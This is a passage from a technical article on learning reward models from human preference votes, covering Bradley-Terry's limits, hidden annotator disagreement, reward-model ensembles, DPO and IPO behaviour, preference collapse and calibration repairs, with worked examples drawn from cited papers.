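Xiao and colleagues are more optimistic that the majority's favourite will rank first. They show that when each pair has one vote, as is usual in reward-model datasets, an answer that wins all its recorded comparisons gets the highest score. But an answer that 60% of people prefer to each of nine others would win all nine votes only about 1% of the time, if different people cast them independently. If each pair has several votes and the developer replaces them with the majority's choice before training,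 an answer that wins a majority in all its recorded comparisons gets the highest score. The model's probabilities then describe majorities of annotators instead of individuals.

### What anonymous votes can't reveal

An answer that mentions the Pell Grant would also win 41.5% of the votes if everyone scored it 0.34 points lower than the answer that leaves it out. In that population, the answer without the grant has the higher average score, while in the original population the answer that mentions it does. Both populations produce the same votes, so no method can tell them apart from the votes alone. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no method can always recover the order of average scores from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data.

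Their proof assumes that people always choose the answer they like better. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* extends the result to every continuous link function, including Bradley-Terry's. One version of its proof works like this:

1. Start with a population where everyone scores A one point above B. A wins 73.1% of the votes.
2. Make nine tenths of the people indifferent and multiply everyone else's gap by ten. The average gap is still one point, but A wins only 55% of the votes.
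3. Repeat with a hundredth of the people and a gap of 100 points. A now wins 50.5%.

Across this series, the gap in average scores stays the same while the votes get closer and closer to coin flips, so no fixed number of votes is enough to find the right order in every case. This result relies on a strict definition of learning, in which the number of votes needed may depend on the average scores but not on how people differ. A still wins a majority in each case, and enough votes would eventually show that. The Pell Grant example is a more serious problem, because the order by votes is the opposite of the order by average score, and more votes only make the developer more confident in it.

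Votes may also contain no information about average scores. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, construct populations in which a few people feel strongly and the rest hardly care. Suppose everyone scores all the answers equally except A, which 1% of people score ten points above the others and 99% score 0.02 points below them. Every pair then splits 50-50. If each person's least-liked answer counts as zero, A's average score is 0.1 and every other answer's is 0.02. With one vote per person, a developer could find A only by luck. Gölz and colleagues prove that if gaps can be as large as ten points, no method can guarantee more than about a fifth of the best possible average when there are many answers. This worst-case result doesn't show how much real chatbots lose.

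The amount of disagreement is also hidden. If 74.1% of votes favour A over B, half the people could have a score gap of four points and the other half none, or everyone could have a gap of 1.05 points. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* proves that no method that minimises an average loss over anonymous votes can reliably estimate the variance of people's score gaps.

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines when data can show whether a split vote comes from lasting differences between people, from ties that a forced choice hides, or from both. For example, A could get 70% of the votes if 40% of people prefer it and the other 60% have no preference and split evenly.

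### What anonymous votes can reveal

With unlimited anonymous votes, an analyst can find the frequency for every pair, and therefore the Borda order. The analyst can also check whether any single set of scores fits those frequencies, but has to make assumptions about the groups behind the votes to learn more about those groups.

*On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) makes the strong assumption that the population consists of exactly two groups, each following Bradley-Terry. It shows that, with at least five answers, the exact pair frequencies almost always determine both groups' scores. Counting makes the number five plausible. Five answers form ten pairs, and there are nine unknowns: four score gaps for each group and the share of people in one of them. With four answers, there are seven unknowns but only six pairs.

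The theorem holds only "almost always", and *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026), a survey, notes that Zhao and Xia constructed an exception in 2019. More importantly, the theorem assumes the frequencies are exact. Real frequencies contain sampling error, and with ten frequencies for nine unknowns, there is little extra data to offset it. A third group would add five more unknowns, so five answers would no longer be enough. Most preference datasets don't even have votes on all ten pairs for a prompt.

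Siththaranjan and colleagues used Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data to train reward models that output a normal distribution of scores for each answer instead of a single score. They then measured the share of the total variation in scores that came from differences between answers' average scores. This share was 89% for a model trained on helpfulness votes and 77% for one trained on harmlessness votes, but only 53% for one trained on both. A second version of the method showed the same pattern, with shares of 63%, 53% and 41%.

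So the reward model detected the mixture of two sets of instructions, even though the data didn't show which instructions each vote followed. This is good evidence that the method can detect a large hidden difference. But it can't identify why a distribution is wide, because one person's inconsistent choices also widen it. The figures also depend heavily on the assumed form of the distribution, since the second version's 63% for helpfulness alone isn't far above the first version's 53% for the mixture.

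### Linking two votes to one person

Disagreement between people is much easier to separate from noise when we know which votes came from the same person, even if we don't know who that person is. Suppose everyone compares A with B and then B with C. In the population where half the people have four-point gaps and half are indifferent, 60.7% choose A and then B. If everyone had four-point gaps but clicked at random on half of their votes, the share would be 54.9%, because careless clicks would be independent of each other. The correlation between the two votes is 0.30 in the divided population and zero in the careless one. With about 45 people, a correlation of 0.30 would be two standard errors from zero.

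Preference votes alone cannot distinguish people who click at random on every question from people who are indifferent between the options. Telling them apart takes an attention check or some other information.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* uses linked votes to estimate how much people's score gaps vary:

variance of gaps ≈ (P(same person chooses A twice) − P(A over B)²) / slope²

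The slope of the logistic curve at the average gap g is σ(g)(1 − σ(g)). In the divided population, the same person chooses A over B twice with probability 0.607, which is 0.058 more than 0.549, the square of the probability of choosing A once (0.741). The average gap is 2, so the slope is 0.105, and dividing 0.058 by the square of the slope gives an estimated variance of 5.3. This is a rough approximation of the true variance, 4, but it is closer than zero, the value ordinary Bradley-Terry training implicitly uses.

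This method doesn't require anyone to answer the same question twice. A network learns from people's votes how one person's choices on two different questions are related, and the formula then applies the network to a question paired with itself. The method assumes that a person's votes are independent once their type is known, which fails if people hedge or remember earlier answers. It also assumes that the network extrapolates correctly to identical questions, which may not be in its training data.

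*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) shows that binary comparisons can't identify the hidden preferences in a population if each person supplies a finite amount of data, even when each person's votes are linked and there are infinitely many people. Rankings of three or more answers can identify those preferences, even if the rankings are incomplete. This doesn't conflict with the variance formula, because a variance is only one summary of how people differ.

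### Matching vote shares with several reward models

Halpern and colleagues don't try to recover the real groups. They train several reward models, called an ensemble, and require only that the ensemble's votes match people's. Each reward model has a weight, and the weights add up to 1. For a prompt and two answers A and B:

predicted share for A = total weight of the reward models that score A above B

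An ensemble is ε-pairwise calibrated if the average squared difference between its predicted shares and the actual shares is at most ε. Each reward model's whole vote goes to the answer it scores higher, so a score gap of 0.01 counts as much as a gap of 10.

In principle, a fairly small ensemble of reward models can closely match the share of people who prefer each response. Suppose k reward models copy k randomly chosen annotators. On a pair where a share p of people prefer A, the ensemble's expected squared error is p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). Some ensemble of 25 therefore has an average squared error of at most 0.01, or a typical miss of at most 10 percentage points. The proof assumes that a reward model can copy any annotator perfectly, and it doesn't show how to find the right ensemble. Halpern and colleagues prove that finding a perfect ensemble is computationally intractable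 in general, even for a single prompt with known vote shares.

Their practical method builds the ensemble one reward model at a time. It trains the first on the vote shares and each later one on the remaining error, readjusting all the weights after every addition. They trained up to eight reward models this way, mostly from versions of Llama-3-8B, on four datasets. On held-out prompts, two to four reward models were enough to beat the best possible deterministic reward model on every dataset. The gains levelled off at around six models.

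That baseline predicts choice probabilities poorly when annotators are divided, because it always picks the majority's choice and so predicts either 0% or 100%. If 63% of annotators prefer A, it predicts 100%, for a squared error of 0.137. Predicting 50% would give 0.017. A constant prediction of 50% has a lower squared error than the baseline on every pair where the majority is smaller than 75%.

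Two reward models with equal weights can predict 50% when they disagree, so any ensemble that splits on close pairs would get some of the improvement. The baseline is given the majority's choice on the test pairs, an advantage no trained model has. But it isn't a Bradley-Terry model, whose probability can take any value between 0 and 1. The experiment therefore doesn't show that an ensemble matches vote shares better than the probabilities of one ordinary reward model would.

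A good match also doesn't show that the reward models correspond to real groups. Halpern and colleagues found that the members of each ensemble ranked new answers differently, but many different ensembles can produce the same vote shares. For example, suppose votes split 50-50 on every pair among three answers. Two equally weighted reward models with opposite rankings match these votes as well as six equally weighted models that cover every possible ranking, but neither of the two ranks the middle answer first.

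### How evenly annotators split

Halpern and colleagues also report the average majority share, which is the share of annotators who chose the more popular answer in each pair. The last column shows roughly what that average would be if every annotator chose by coin flip.

| Dataset | Pairs | Annotators per pair | Average majority share | Coin flips alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MultiPref | 9,413 | 4.0 | 63% | 69% |
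| HelpSteer2 | 21,000 | 3.5 | 74% | 72–73% |
| Reddit TL;DR | 3,217 | 7.56 | 84% | about 65% |

(The fourth dataset, PersonalLLM, has an average of 76%, but its ten "annotators" are reward models.)

The majority's average share of coin flips is more than 50% because one side usually gets ahead by chance. Four flips split 4–0 an eighth of the time, 3–1 half the time and 2–2 the rest, so the average is 68.75%. MultiPref's 63% is lower, which is very hard to explain if four people chose one of the two answers in every pair.

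Ties are the likely reason. Halpern and colleagues write that they excluded annotations that marked a tie, but they list the resulting shares as 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. If they had also removed ties from the total, some pairs would have three votes and shares such as 67%. A majority share of 25% is also impossible without ties, but it makes sense if one annotator chose an answer, the other three marked a tie, and the total stayed at four. The 63% would then be the share of all annotators who chose the more popular answer, which understates agreement among those who had a preference.

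The same counting would distort the training targets. If one annotator chose A and three called it a tie, A's target would be 25%. An ensemble that matched that target would give B the other 75%, although nobody chose B.

HelpSteer2's 74% is barely above what coin flips would give, but it also depends on how ties are counted, because annotators rated each answer's helpfulness separately instead of choosing between the two. Only the figure for summaries of Reddit posts is far above chance. A better way to compare datasets is to measure how often two randomly chosen annotators of the same pair agree, because with forced choices, coin flips give 50% however many annotators there are.

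## Deciding whether a mismatch matters

Suppose people choose A over B 75% of the time and a reward model predicts 95%. Whether that error does harm depends on how the developer uses the scores.

### Picking the best of several responses

In best-of-n sampling, a chatbot writes n responses to a prompt and the user sees the one with the highest reward score, so the choice depends only on the order of the scores.

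Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) argue in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* that a reward model needs only order consistency, which means putting any two responses in the same order as their true scores. They assume that annotators pick the better response more often as the gap between the true scores grows, but the curve needn't be logistic.

Their alternative to Bradley-Terry turns each comparison into two training examples, with the winner labeled "won" and the loser labeled "lost". An ordinary classifier learns to predict the label from the prompt and a single response, and its log-odds of "won" serve as the score. For responses to the same prompt, the score reflects the chance of winning against whatever opponents the data contain, so it gives the Borda order. Bradley-Terry would give the same order with plenty of votes spread equally over the pairs,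 but the two methods can differ when votes are few or noisy.

Sun and colleagues compared Bradley-Terry reward models with classifiers in more than 12,000 runs, using six language models and two Anthropic datasets. They used an existing reward model in place of annotators, and between 5% and 38% of its labels contradicted its own scores. They then used each newly trained reward model to select the best of 500 responses, and scored the selected responses with the existing model. The classifiers generally did better, but Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

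This is good evidence that developers can pick good responses without the Bradley-Terry loss. It doesn't show what happens when people's choices violate Bradley-Terry, because the labels came from a logistic function of the differences between the stand-in's scores, so there was always a true order for the reward models to find. No such order exists when majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

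The paper also proves that a reward model must be order consistent if it agrees closely enough with the labels, but chatbot data don't come close to meeting the conditions. To guarantee the right order on 80% of pairs, the reward model would have to agree with about 99.8% of labels. Annotators would also have to favour the better response about 99% of the time on nearly every pair. In the video study discussed earlier, two annotators agreed only 67% of the time.

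A mismatch matters for best-of-n sampling if it is large enough to change the order of the responses. In *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) show that if a model's average loss is d above the lowest possible, its accuracy is at most √(2d) below the best possible. Suppose people choose A over B 70% of the time and the model predicts just under 50%. Its extra loss is 0.082, so its accuracy can be at most 40.6 percentage points below the best possible. The actual gap is 40 points, because the model is right 30% of the time instead of 70%. High accuracy doesn't limit the loss, however, because a model with hugely stretched scores can have a terrible loss and still order the responses perfectly.

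Accuracy on random pairs can also hide errors that affect best-of-n sampling. Suppose a reward model is perfect except that it gives top scores to responses with a bad habit, which 1% of responses have. Only about 2% of random pairs contain exactly one such response, so accuracy barely drops. But a batch of 500 responses contains at least one 99.3% of the time, and best-of-n sampling will then select a response with the habit.

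### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning raises the average score, which depends on how far apart the scores are as well as their order. Say one chatbot's answers always score 2, while another's score 0 half the time and 3 the other half. The first has the higher average, 2 against 1.5. If the top score were 5 instead of 3, the answers would still be in the same order, but the second chatbot would have the higher average, at 2.5.

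The penalty for drifting from the starting model also makes the size of the gaps matter. At the optimum, the odds that the chatbot writes A and not B are

trained odds = starting odds × exp(score gap / β)

where β is the weight of the penalty. A 75% preference is a score gap of log 3, or 1.10. With β at 0.1, the exponential is 3 to the tenth power, or 59,049. A chatbot that started with equal odds would therefore write A 99.998% of the time. The table gives the same calculation for other preferences and weights.

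| Share of people who choose A | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 51% | 51% | 52.0% | 59.9% |
| 55% | 55% | 59.9% | 88.1% |
| 60% | 60% | 69.2% | 98.3% |
| 75% | 75% | 90.0% | 99.998% |

When a model starts out equally likely to give either of two responses and the penalty is weak (β = 0.1), mistaking a 75% preference for a 60% one hardly changes how often the model gives the preferred response. Mistaking a 55% preference for a 45% one lowers that rate from 88.1% to 11.9%. Most of the harm here therefore comes from errors that cross 50%, much as in best-of-n sampling.

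The other errors also matter when the chatbot starts out writing one response much more often than the other. Suppose it initially writes B 1,000 times as often as A. A reward gap that corresponds to a 75% chance of people choosing A over B would raise A's share to 98.3%, but a gap that corresponds to a 60% chance would raise it only to 5.5%.

If a reward model stretches every gap by the same factor, this has the same effect as lowering β. A developer who tunes β by looking at the chatbot's output will largely correct for this without noticing. But no single β can fix a reward model whose gaps are correct for coding but twice as wide as they should be for casual chat.

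### Preference collapse and preference matching

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, object to the 99.998% itself. They want the chatbot to write A three times as often as B if 75% of people prefer A to B, which they call preference matching. Formally, preference matching means that the chatbot writes each response with its Plackett-Luce first-choice probability among all possible responses. Standard RLHF achieves this only if β is 1 and the starting model writes every response equally often, which no real language model does.

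If β is 1 and the starting odds are 1,000 to 1 against A, a chatbot trained on a three-to-one preference for A writes A only 0.3% of the time. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case, where the output all but ignores some people's preferences, preference collapse. Even a perfect reward model can't prevent this, because the imbalance comes from the starting model. They found such imbalances in Llama-2-7B. When it wrote two responses to a prompt, one was usually far more probable than the other, while the reward model's choice probabilities were much more spread out. They suspect that length is a cause, because a text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities and shrinks quickly as the text gets longer.

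Their remedy replaces the usual penalty with a bonus R(π) that depends only on the probability π of a response. They work out what the bonus has to be:

1. When the average of reward plus bonus is at its maximum, r + R(π) + πR′(π) has the same value for every response, where R′ is the slope of R.
2. In a matched chatbot, r is log π plus a constant.
3. The slope of π × R(π) must therefore be −log π plus a constant, which gives R(π) = −log π, apart from terms that don't affect the optimum.

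The average of −log π is the entropy, a standard measure of variety. A matched chatbot maximises reward plus entropy, with a weight of exactly 1 on the entropy. The starting model no longer appears in the formula.

The starting model also keeps the text readable. When the researchers trained a small model, OPT-1.3B, with the new bonus, it didn't produce natural text. Its perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text's words are, was about 2,344, compared with 7 under standard RLHF. There are vastly more nonsensical texts than sensible ones. If a million nonsensical texts each score ten points below a sensible one, together they are still 45 times as likely as the sensible one.

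Xiao and colleagues therefore apply the bonus only to text that the starting model finds likely enough, and keep the ordinary penalty for the rest. At β = 1, this reduced the divergence between the chatbot's relative probabilities and the reward model's by 29% for Llama-2-7B and 41% for OPT-1.3B. For Llama, the average response also grew from 108 to 254 tokens. The divergence is calculated without human votes, so a reduction means a better match to the reward model, but not necessarily to people.

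Matching individual texts also doesn't ensure that kinds of answer get the right shares. The kind that can be phrased in more ways gets too large a share, as it does with inclusive learning.

### Mirroring vote shares or giving the better answer

To show why proportions matter, Xiao and colleagues imagine a restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish. The chain should decide differently if its customers split 90–10 than if they split 20–80. They cite earlier work in which language models often put over 99% of their probability on the dominant opinion. They want a model's probabilities to match people's preferences only for prompts that depend on opinion or taste, not for those with a single correct answer.

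Someone who asks a question once may be worse off with a chatbot that gives each answer as often as people vote for it. Suppose 75% of users always want A and 25% always want B. A chatbot that always writes A satisfies 75% of users. One that writes A 75% of the time and B 25% of the time satisfies 62.5% on average, since 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625. The users who want B are better off with the second chatbot, because they get B a quarter of the time instead of never.

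What the chatbot should do depends largely on why people vote differently. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, the longer version of Sun and colleagues' paper, sets out one set of assumptions behind the usual reading of the votes, in which each response has a single true utility and each annotator judges it with a personal bias. Under those assumptions, the 25% who chose B have misjudged the responses, and mirroring the votes repeats their mistakes to a quarter of users. If those annotators instead have different tastes, the chatbot would do better to ask users what they want or give both options.

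The restaurant chain doesn't need a chatbot that picks dishes at random either, because a single answer can state that about 90% of customers prefer one dish. Mirroring how often people choose each option makes more sense when many outputs are meant to represent a population, as in a simulated survey. Calibration matters there because if the reward model's probability for a two-way choice is off by 10 percentage points, the survey result will be off by the same amount.

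### DPO and unanimous votes

No finite score gap can match a unanimous vote. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that DPO's penalty, whose strength is set by β, stops working when a vote is unanimous. An infinite gap makes the exponential in the formula for the trained odds infinite whatever the value of β, so the trained model never writes the losing answer. This can happen even when people in general disagree, because a handful of voters will often agree by chance.

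RLHF has the same optimum in theory. In practice, developers limit how closely the reward model fits the votes, so the gaps between its rewards stay finite and the penalty still works. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that DPO loses this protection because it has no separate reward model, although stopping training early still helps.

They trace the problem to the log-odds. In their general objective, a chatbot maximises the average of Ψ(p) minus the usual penalty. Here p is how often people choose its response over one from a fixed source, and Ψ can be any function that never decreases. If people follow Bradley-Terry, setting Ψ to the log-odds gives both RLHF and DPO. A rise in p from 99% to 99.7% increases the log-odds about as much as a rise from 50% to 75%. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) instead sets Ψ(p) to p, which can't go above 1.

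The next table shows how often the trained model writes A, for two answers with equal starting odds.

| Share of votes for A | DPO, β = 1 | DPO, β = 0.1 | IPO, β = 1 | IPO, β = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 75% | 75% | 99.998% | 56.2% | 92.4% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 62.2% | 99.3% |

The same β doesn't make DPO and IPO equally cautious, because it is weighed against log-odds in DPO and against probabilities in IPO. In the bottom row, β still affects IPO but no longer affects DPO.

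IPO trains a model to raise the winner's probability relative to the loser's by a target factor whose logarithm is 1/(2β). With β at 0.1, the logarithm is 5 and the factor is about 148. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) criticises IPO for giving every pair the same target, whether the preference is weak or strong. This criticism is strongest for data with one vote per pair. When several people vote on a pair, opposing votes pull in opposite directions, so a 75–25 split gives an average target of 2.5 for the logarithm.

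IPO doesn't assume Bradley-Terry, so a logistic function of its scores doesn't need to match the vote shares. But it still gives each response one number, the average share of votes that response wins against responses from the fixed source. This is the Borda count again, so the ranking still depends on which responses the source tends to produce.

The evidence for IPO in the paper comes from toy problems. With three answers and one vote on each pair, DPO gave the overall winner a probability of nearly 100% at every penalty weight, while IPO stayed close to the starting model when the penalty was strong. In another test, answer D beat each of its three rivals 75% of the time. Answer A beat B 99% of the time but lost to C and D 75% of the time. IPO chose D, and DPO reportedly chose A when β was 0.1. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues attribute DPO's choice to the 99% figure, but that can't be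 the whole explanation. When every pair has the same number of votes, the fitted scores rank the answers by total wins. D wins 75% of its comparisons and A wins about 50%, so an exact DPO fit would also put D first. DPO may have chosen A because of uneven samples or unfinished training.

Ordering every pair correctly doesn't guarantee that DPO improves the output either. As Wills and colleagues note, DPO's implied scores measure changes from the starting model. If the model initially writes B 1,000 times as often as A, training could double A's relative probability and still leave B 500 times as likely. Both answers could also lose probability to a third.

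### Training that tolerates a wrong preference model

Several recent methods promise to work when the preference model is wrong, but they address different problems.

Gopalan and colleagues address the case where a language model can't express people's scores. In their three-answer example, A, B and C have true scores of 2, 3 and 1, and DPO made B, the best answer, the least likely. With β at 1, training lowers the average true score of the output from 2.00 to 1.85. Their method, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable number for each response to the loss, but allows only numbers that wouldn't affect what RLHF does to the language model. In the example, AuxDPO can add 1.5 for A and B and 0 for C, so the language model only has to contribute −0.5 for A and 0.5 for B. The totals, 1, 2 and 0, fit the votes exactly, and training now raises B's probability. In tests on real language models, AuxDPO consistently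 matched held-out preferences better than DPO did. The theory behind it still assumes that people follow Bradley-Terry.

Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning*, add a second preference model that needn't give each response a single score. It judges the pairs in the dataset as well as fresh pairs from the starting model. The training loss has three parts:

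loss = loss on the real votes − loss on the second model's votes for the same pairs + loss on its votes for the fresh pairs

The last two parts cancel on average if the developer knows which model wrote the original responses. In any one dataset, they offset some of the chance variation in which pairs it contains. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, 77–81% of the resulting responses beat those from existing methods.

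That is a large gain, but it comes from making better use of limited data. Ye and colleagues prove that part of the expected loss of reward comes from the wrong preference model and part from sampling noise, and their method reduces only the part from noise. With unlimited votes, a developer would end up with the same misspecified model with or without the method.

Wills and colleagues show why a bigger network can't remove that remaining part. They add up the log-odds around each loop of three responses, square each total and average the squares over loops. They call the result the triangle-curl, and it is zero exactly when the preferences fit Bradley-Terry. Their upper bound on DPO's extra loss has one term for what the network can't express and another for the triangle-curl. Making the network bigger shrinks only the first term. Under further assumptions, they prove that the extra loss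 can't fall below an amount proportional to the triangle-curl.

*Sign-SZPO* (2025) presents a reinforcement learning method for cases where the link function is unknown. *Mind the Gap* (2026) gives guarantees for preference learning that hold even when Bradley-Terry is wrong, but it assumes one score per response, which can't represent cyclic preferences.

### Predicting comparisons that nobody has made

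A reward model or leaderboard often has to predict how often people would choose A over C from votes on A against B and B against C. Bradley-Terry does this by multiplying the odds of A over B by the odds of B over C. Suppose people choose B over C 1% of the time, which is odds of 1 to 99. If they choose A over B 99% of the time, the odds of A over C are 99 × 1/99, or even. If they choose A over B 99.9% of the time, the odds of A over C are 999/99, or about 10 to 1. Raising one probability by 0.9 percentage points therefore moves the prediction for A over C from 50% to about 91%.

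Xu and Kankanhalli (2025), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, analyse this effect. For small changes, their result amounts to

change in P(A over C) ≈ change in P(A over B) × P(A over C)(1 − P(A over C)) / (P(A over B)(1 − P(A over B)))

In the example, the multiplier is initially 25, but it is only 1.3 if A beats B 75% of the time and the prediction for A over C is 50%. Large multipliers are rare unless some preferences are nearly certain. If the two known probabilities were equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100%, the paper's formula gives a multiplier above 2 in 7.4% of cases and above 10 in 0.3%. Near-certain preferences are probably more common than this assumption implies in data about dangerous requests, where almost everyone may reject the same answer. They are less common between leading chatbots, which may be one reason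 Elo predicts Arena votes well.

Votes are also bad at measuring near-certain preferences. If people prefer one answer 99% of the time, there is a 37% chance that 100 votes will include none for the other answer, which makes the fitted gap infinite. If A and C are evenly matched but their comparisons with B are both this one-sided, predicting the A–C result from those comparisons to within a standard error of 5 points would take about 5,000 votes on A–B and another 5,000 on B–C. Asking people to compare A and C directly would take 100 votes for the same precision.

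Xu and Kankanhalli looked for the effect by using DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct on invented preferences among dogs, cats and birds. In one set of runs, the data favoured dogs over cats 99% of the time, the share favouring cats over birds varied from 0 to 100%, and there were no comparisons of dogs with birds. The researchers then asked each trained model 200 times which of two animals it preferred. After fairly small changes in the data, the share of answers favouring one animal over the other swung from nearly 0 to nearly 100%.

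Some of the swings occurred where the theory doesn't predict them, which Xu and Kankanhalli attribute to the model's existing biases or to difficulties in training. The penalty weight, β, could also explain part of the result. If β is 0.1 and the model starts with equal probabilities for two answers, a change from 40% to 60% in the implied preference moves the output from 1.7% to 98.3%, even without any unusual sensitivity. The experiment therefore shows that a DPO-trained model can change its answers abruptly, but it is weaker evidence about why.

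Xu and Kankanhalli describe a trade-off between representing strong preferences accurately and keeping other predictions stable. Label smoothing, for example, gives up accuracy for stability. With ε at 0.05, the model learns about 94% and 95% instead of 99% and 99.9%, and the prediction for A over C moves only from 50% to 54%. But the model then cannot represent a 99.9% rejection rate. They suggest that accuracy may matter more in a model that only has to suppress unsafe behaviour in a narrow domain, and stability in a general-purpose one.

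They also prove that Plackett-Luce probabilities for rankings of three or more items are less sensitive than Bradley-Terry probabilities for pairs, and suggest collecting longer rankings. The lower sensitivity is less helpful for comparing two responses, because the two models are identical for pairs and the predicted probability of choosing A over C would still jump. A ranking that includes A and C does still help, because it compares them directly.

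## Choosing a repair

The developer has to find out which part of the model is wrong before choosing a repair. Correcting the scale of the scores does not let the model represent cyclic preferences, and a model that can represent them can still give badly overconfident probabilities.

### Rescaling the scores

The simplest repair is temperature scaling, which suits a reward model whose gaps are all too wide, or all too narrow, by the same factor. In the earlier example, 1,000 held-out votes gave a factor of 1.47 with a standard error of about 0.11, which is precise enough for a useful correction.

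Rescaling never changes which answer scores higher, and it can't remove a cycle. If a cycle makes the fitted scores of three answers equal, dividing those scores by any number leaves every prediction among the three at 50%.

*CHARM*, by Zhu and colleagues, adds a separate constant to each chatbot's scores, which can reverse the order of two chatbots' answers. This method requires a trustworthy human win rate for each chatbot, and errors on individual prompts remain. If the training votes and the test votes count ties differently, the developer should first apply one rule to both or use a model that gives ties their own probability.

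### Training on vote shares

Temperature scaling assumes that the gaps have the right relative sizes. Majority labels make those sizes hard to learn, because a 3–1 vote and a 4–0 vote both become a plain win. Training on vote shares restores the difference. If a share v of annotators chose A over B, the loss is

loss = −v log σ(gap) − (1 − v) log(1 − σ(gap))

With this loss, a 3–1 vote is fitted best by a gap of log 3, or 1.10, whereas training on the majority label keeps increasing the gap without limit. The loss on a 3–1 vote equals the average loss on the four separate votes, so a developer who already trains on every vote gains nothing by converting them into shares.

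Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, trained 8-billion-parameter Llama models on either vote shares or majority choices and tested them on PPE-Preference, a benchmark of human votes from Chatbot Arena. After training on MultiPref, the log loss was 0.663 with vote shares and 0.911 with majority choices. Predicting 50% for every pair would give 0.693, so the majority-trained model did worse than that baseline. After training on HelpSteer2, majority choices did better, with a log loss of 0.669 against 0.732 for vote shares. The Arena voters were not the annotators who supplied the training labels, so the results also depend on how similar the two groups are.

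The researchers may have pushed the shares away from 50% byCounting each tie as half a vote for each side and then discarding pairs that came out even. If 60% of people prefer A and four randomly chosen people vote, the vote splits evenly 35% of the time, and A's average share in the remaining cases is 65%. Keeping the even splits avoids this exaggeration.

### Ranking comparisons by strength

Developers can also use other signs of how strong a preference is, such as an annotator's "slightly better" or the time taken to answer. These signs are hard to compare across people, as the strength labels in the video study showed. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, use only the order of the signals within similar groups:

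1. Sort the comparisons into groups in which the signal should mean the same thing, for example all those by one annotator.
2. Rank the comparisons in each group from the strongest preference to the weakest.
3. Add an imaginary comparison with a score gap of zero at the bottom.
4. Train the reward model to make these rankings likely under the Plackett-Luce formula, with score gaps in place of scores.

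For a group with one real comparison, the formula gives exp(gap) / (exp(gap) + 1), which is the Bradley-Terry probability. With two comparisons, the order matters. If the model gives the stronger preference a gap of 2 and the weaker one a gap of 0.5, the ranking has a probability of 45.8%. If the gaps are swapped, the probability falls to 14.5%. Ordinary Bradley-Terry training gives the two preferences a joint probability of 54.8% in both cases.

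Kaufmann and colleagues tried three signals on MultiPref. Using agreement among the four annotators raised the RewardBench 2 score by 3.0 points over Bradley-Terry, and matched Bradley-Terry's final score with about 30% fewer pairs. Using stated strength added 0.6 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.41). Using response times didn't help, perhaps because annotators also had to answer other questions about each pair.

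The agreement signal needs several votes per pair, and a developer with those votes could train on the vote shares instead. The experiment didn't include that alternative, so it doesn't show that ranking is worth the extra work. RewardBench 2 also uses correctness labels. The researchers measured the recovery of gap sizes only in simulations. They used the correlation between true and predicted gaps, which stays the same if every predicted gap is doubled.

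The ranking loss can itself distort the scale of the scores. Suppose people choose the favourite 73.1% of the time in every pair, and the strength signal is pure noise. With groups of two, the loss is lowest at a score gap of 0.63 instead of 1, which implies a probability of 65.3%. Anyone who wants probabilities from this method should rescale the scores on held-out votes.

### Giving each response a spread

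Bradley-Terry can express disagreement about two answers only by narrowing the gap between their scores. A Gaussian reward model gives each answer an average score r and a spread s:

P(A over B) = Φ((r(A) − r(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. This is Thurstone's model with a different amount of noise for each answer. Suppose A and B both average 1.5, but A divides opinion, with a spread of 2 against B's 1. A third answer, C, averages 0 with a spread of 1. A and B then split the votes evenly against each other, but people choose B over C 85.6% of the time and A over C only 74.9%. Bradley-Terry can't reproduce this, because an even split forces A and B to have the same score.

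Votes alone don't determine the size of the spreads, because choice probabilities depend only on the ratio of a score gap to its noise. Multiplying every average and every spread by 10 leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so A's spread could be 2 or 20.

Fang and colleagues fix the scale with two more labels per response, which they call anchors. The labels record whether the response clears a low bar, t₁, and a high bar, t₂. If z₁ and z₂ are the points on the normal curve that correspond to the chances of clearing each bar, then

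s = (t₂ − t₁) / (z₁ − z₂)

r = t₁ + s × z₁

Suppose the bars are at −1 and 1, and answer A clears the low bar 89.4% of the time and the high bar 59.9% of the time. Then z₁ is 1.25 and z₂ is 0.25. A's spread is therefore 2 and its average is 1.5. A single bar would not be enough to find both values, because it would give only one equation.

The proof assumes that the anchor labels and the votes come from the same distribution of opinion. A developer would want many people to judge each response against both bars to learn how much they differ about it. Fang and colleagues had no such labels, so they scored each response with a Skywork reward model or a DeepSeek-V4 judge and set the bars at the 25th and 75th percentiles. A single machine score per response does not directly show how much people disagree about it.

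The table gives the log loss on PPE-Preference for the 8-billion-parameter models. All four versions learned from vote shares.

| Model | Trained on MultiPref | Trained on HelpSteer2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bradley-Terry | 0.663 | 0.732 |
| Gaussian, no anchors | 0.660 | 0.754 |
| Gaussian, Skywork anchors | 0.652 | 0.659 |
| Gaussian, DeepSeek-V4-Flash anchors | 0.654 | 0.651 |

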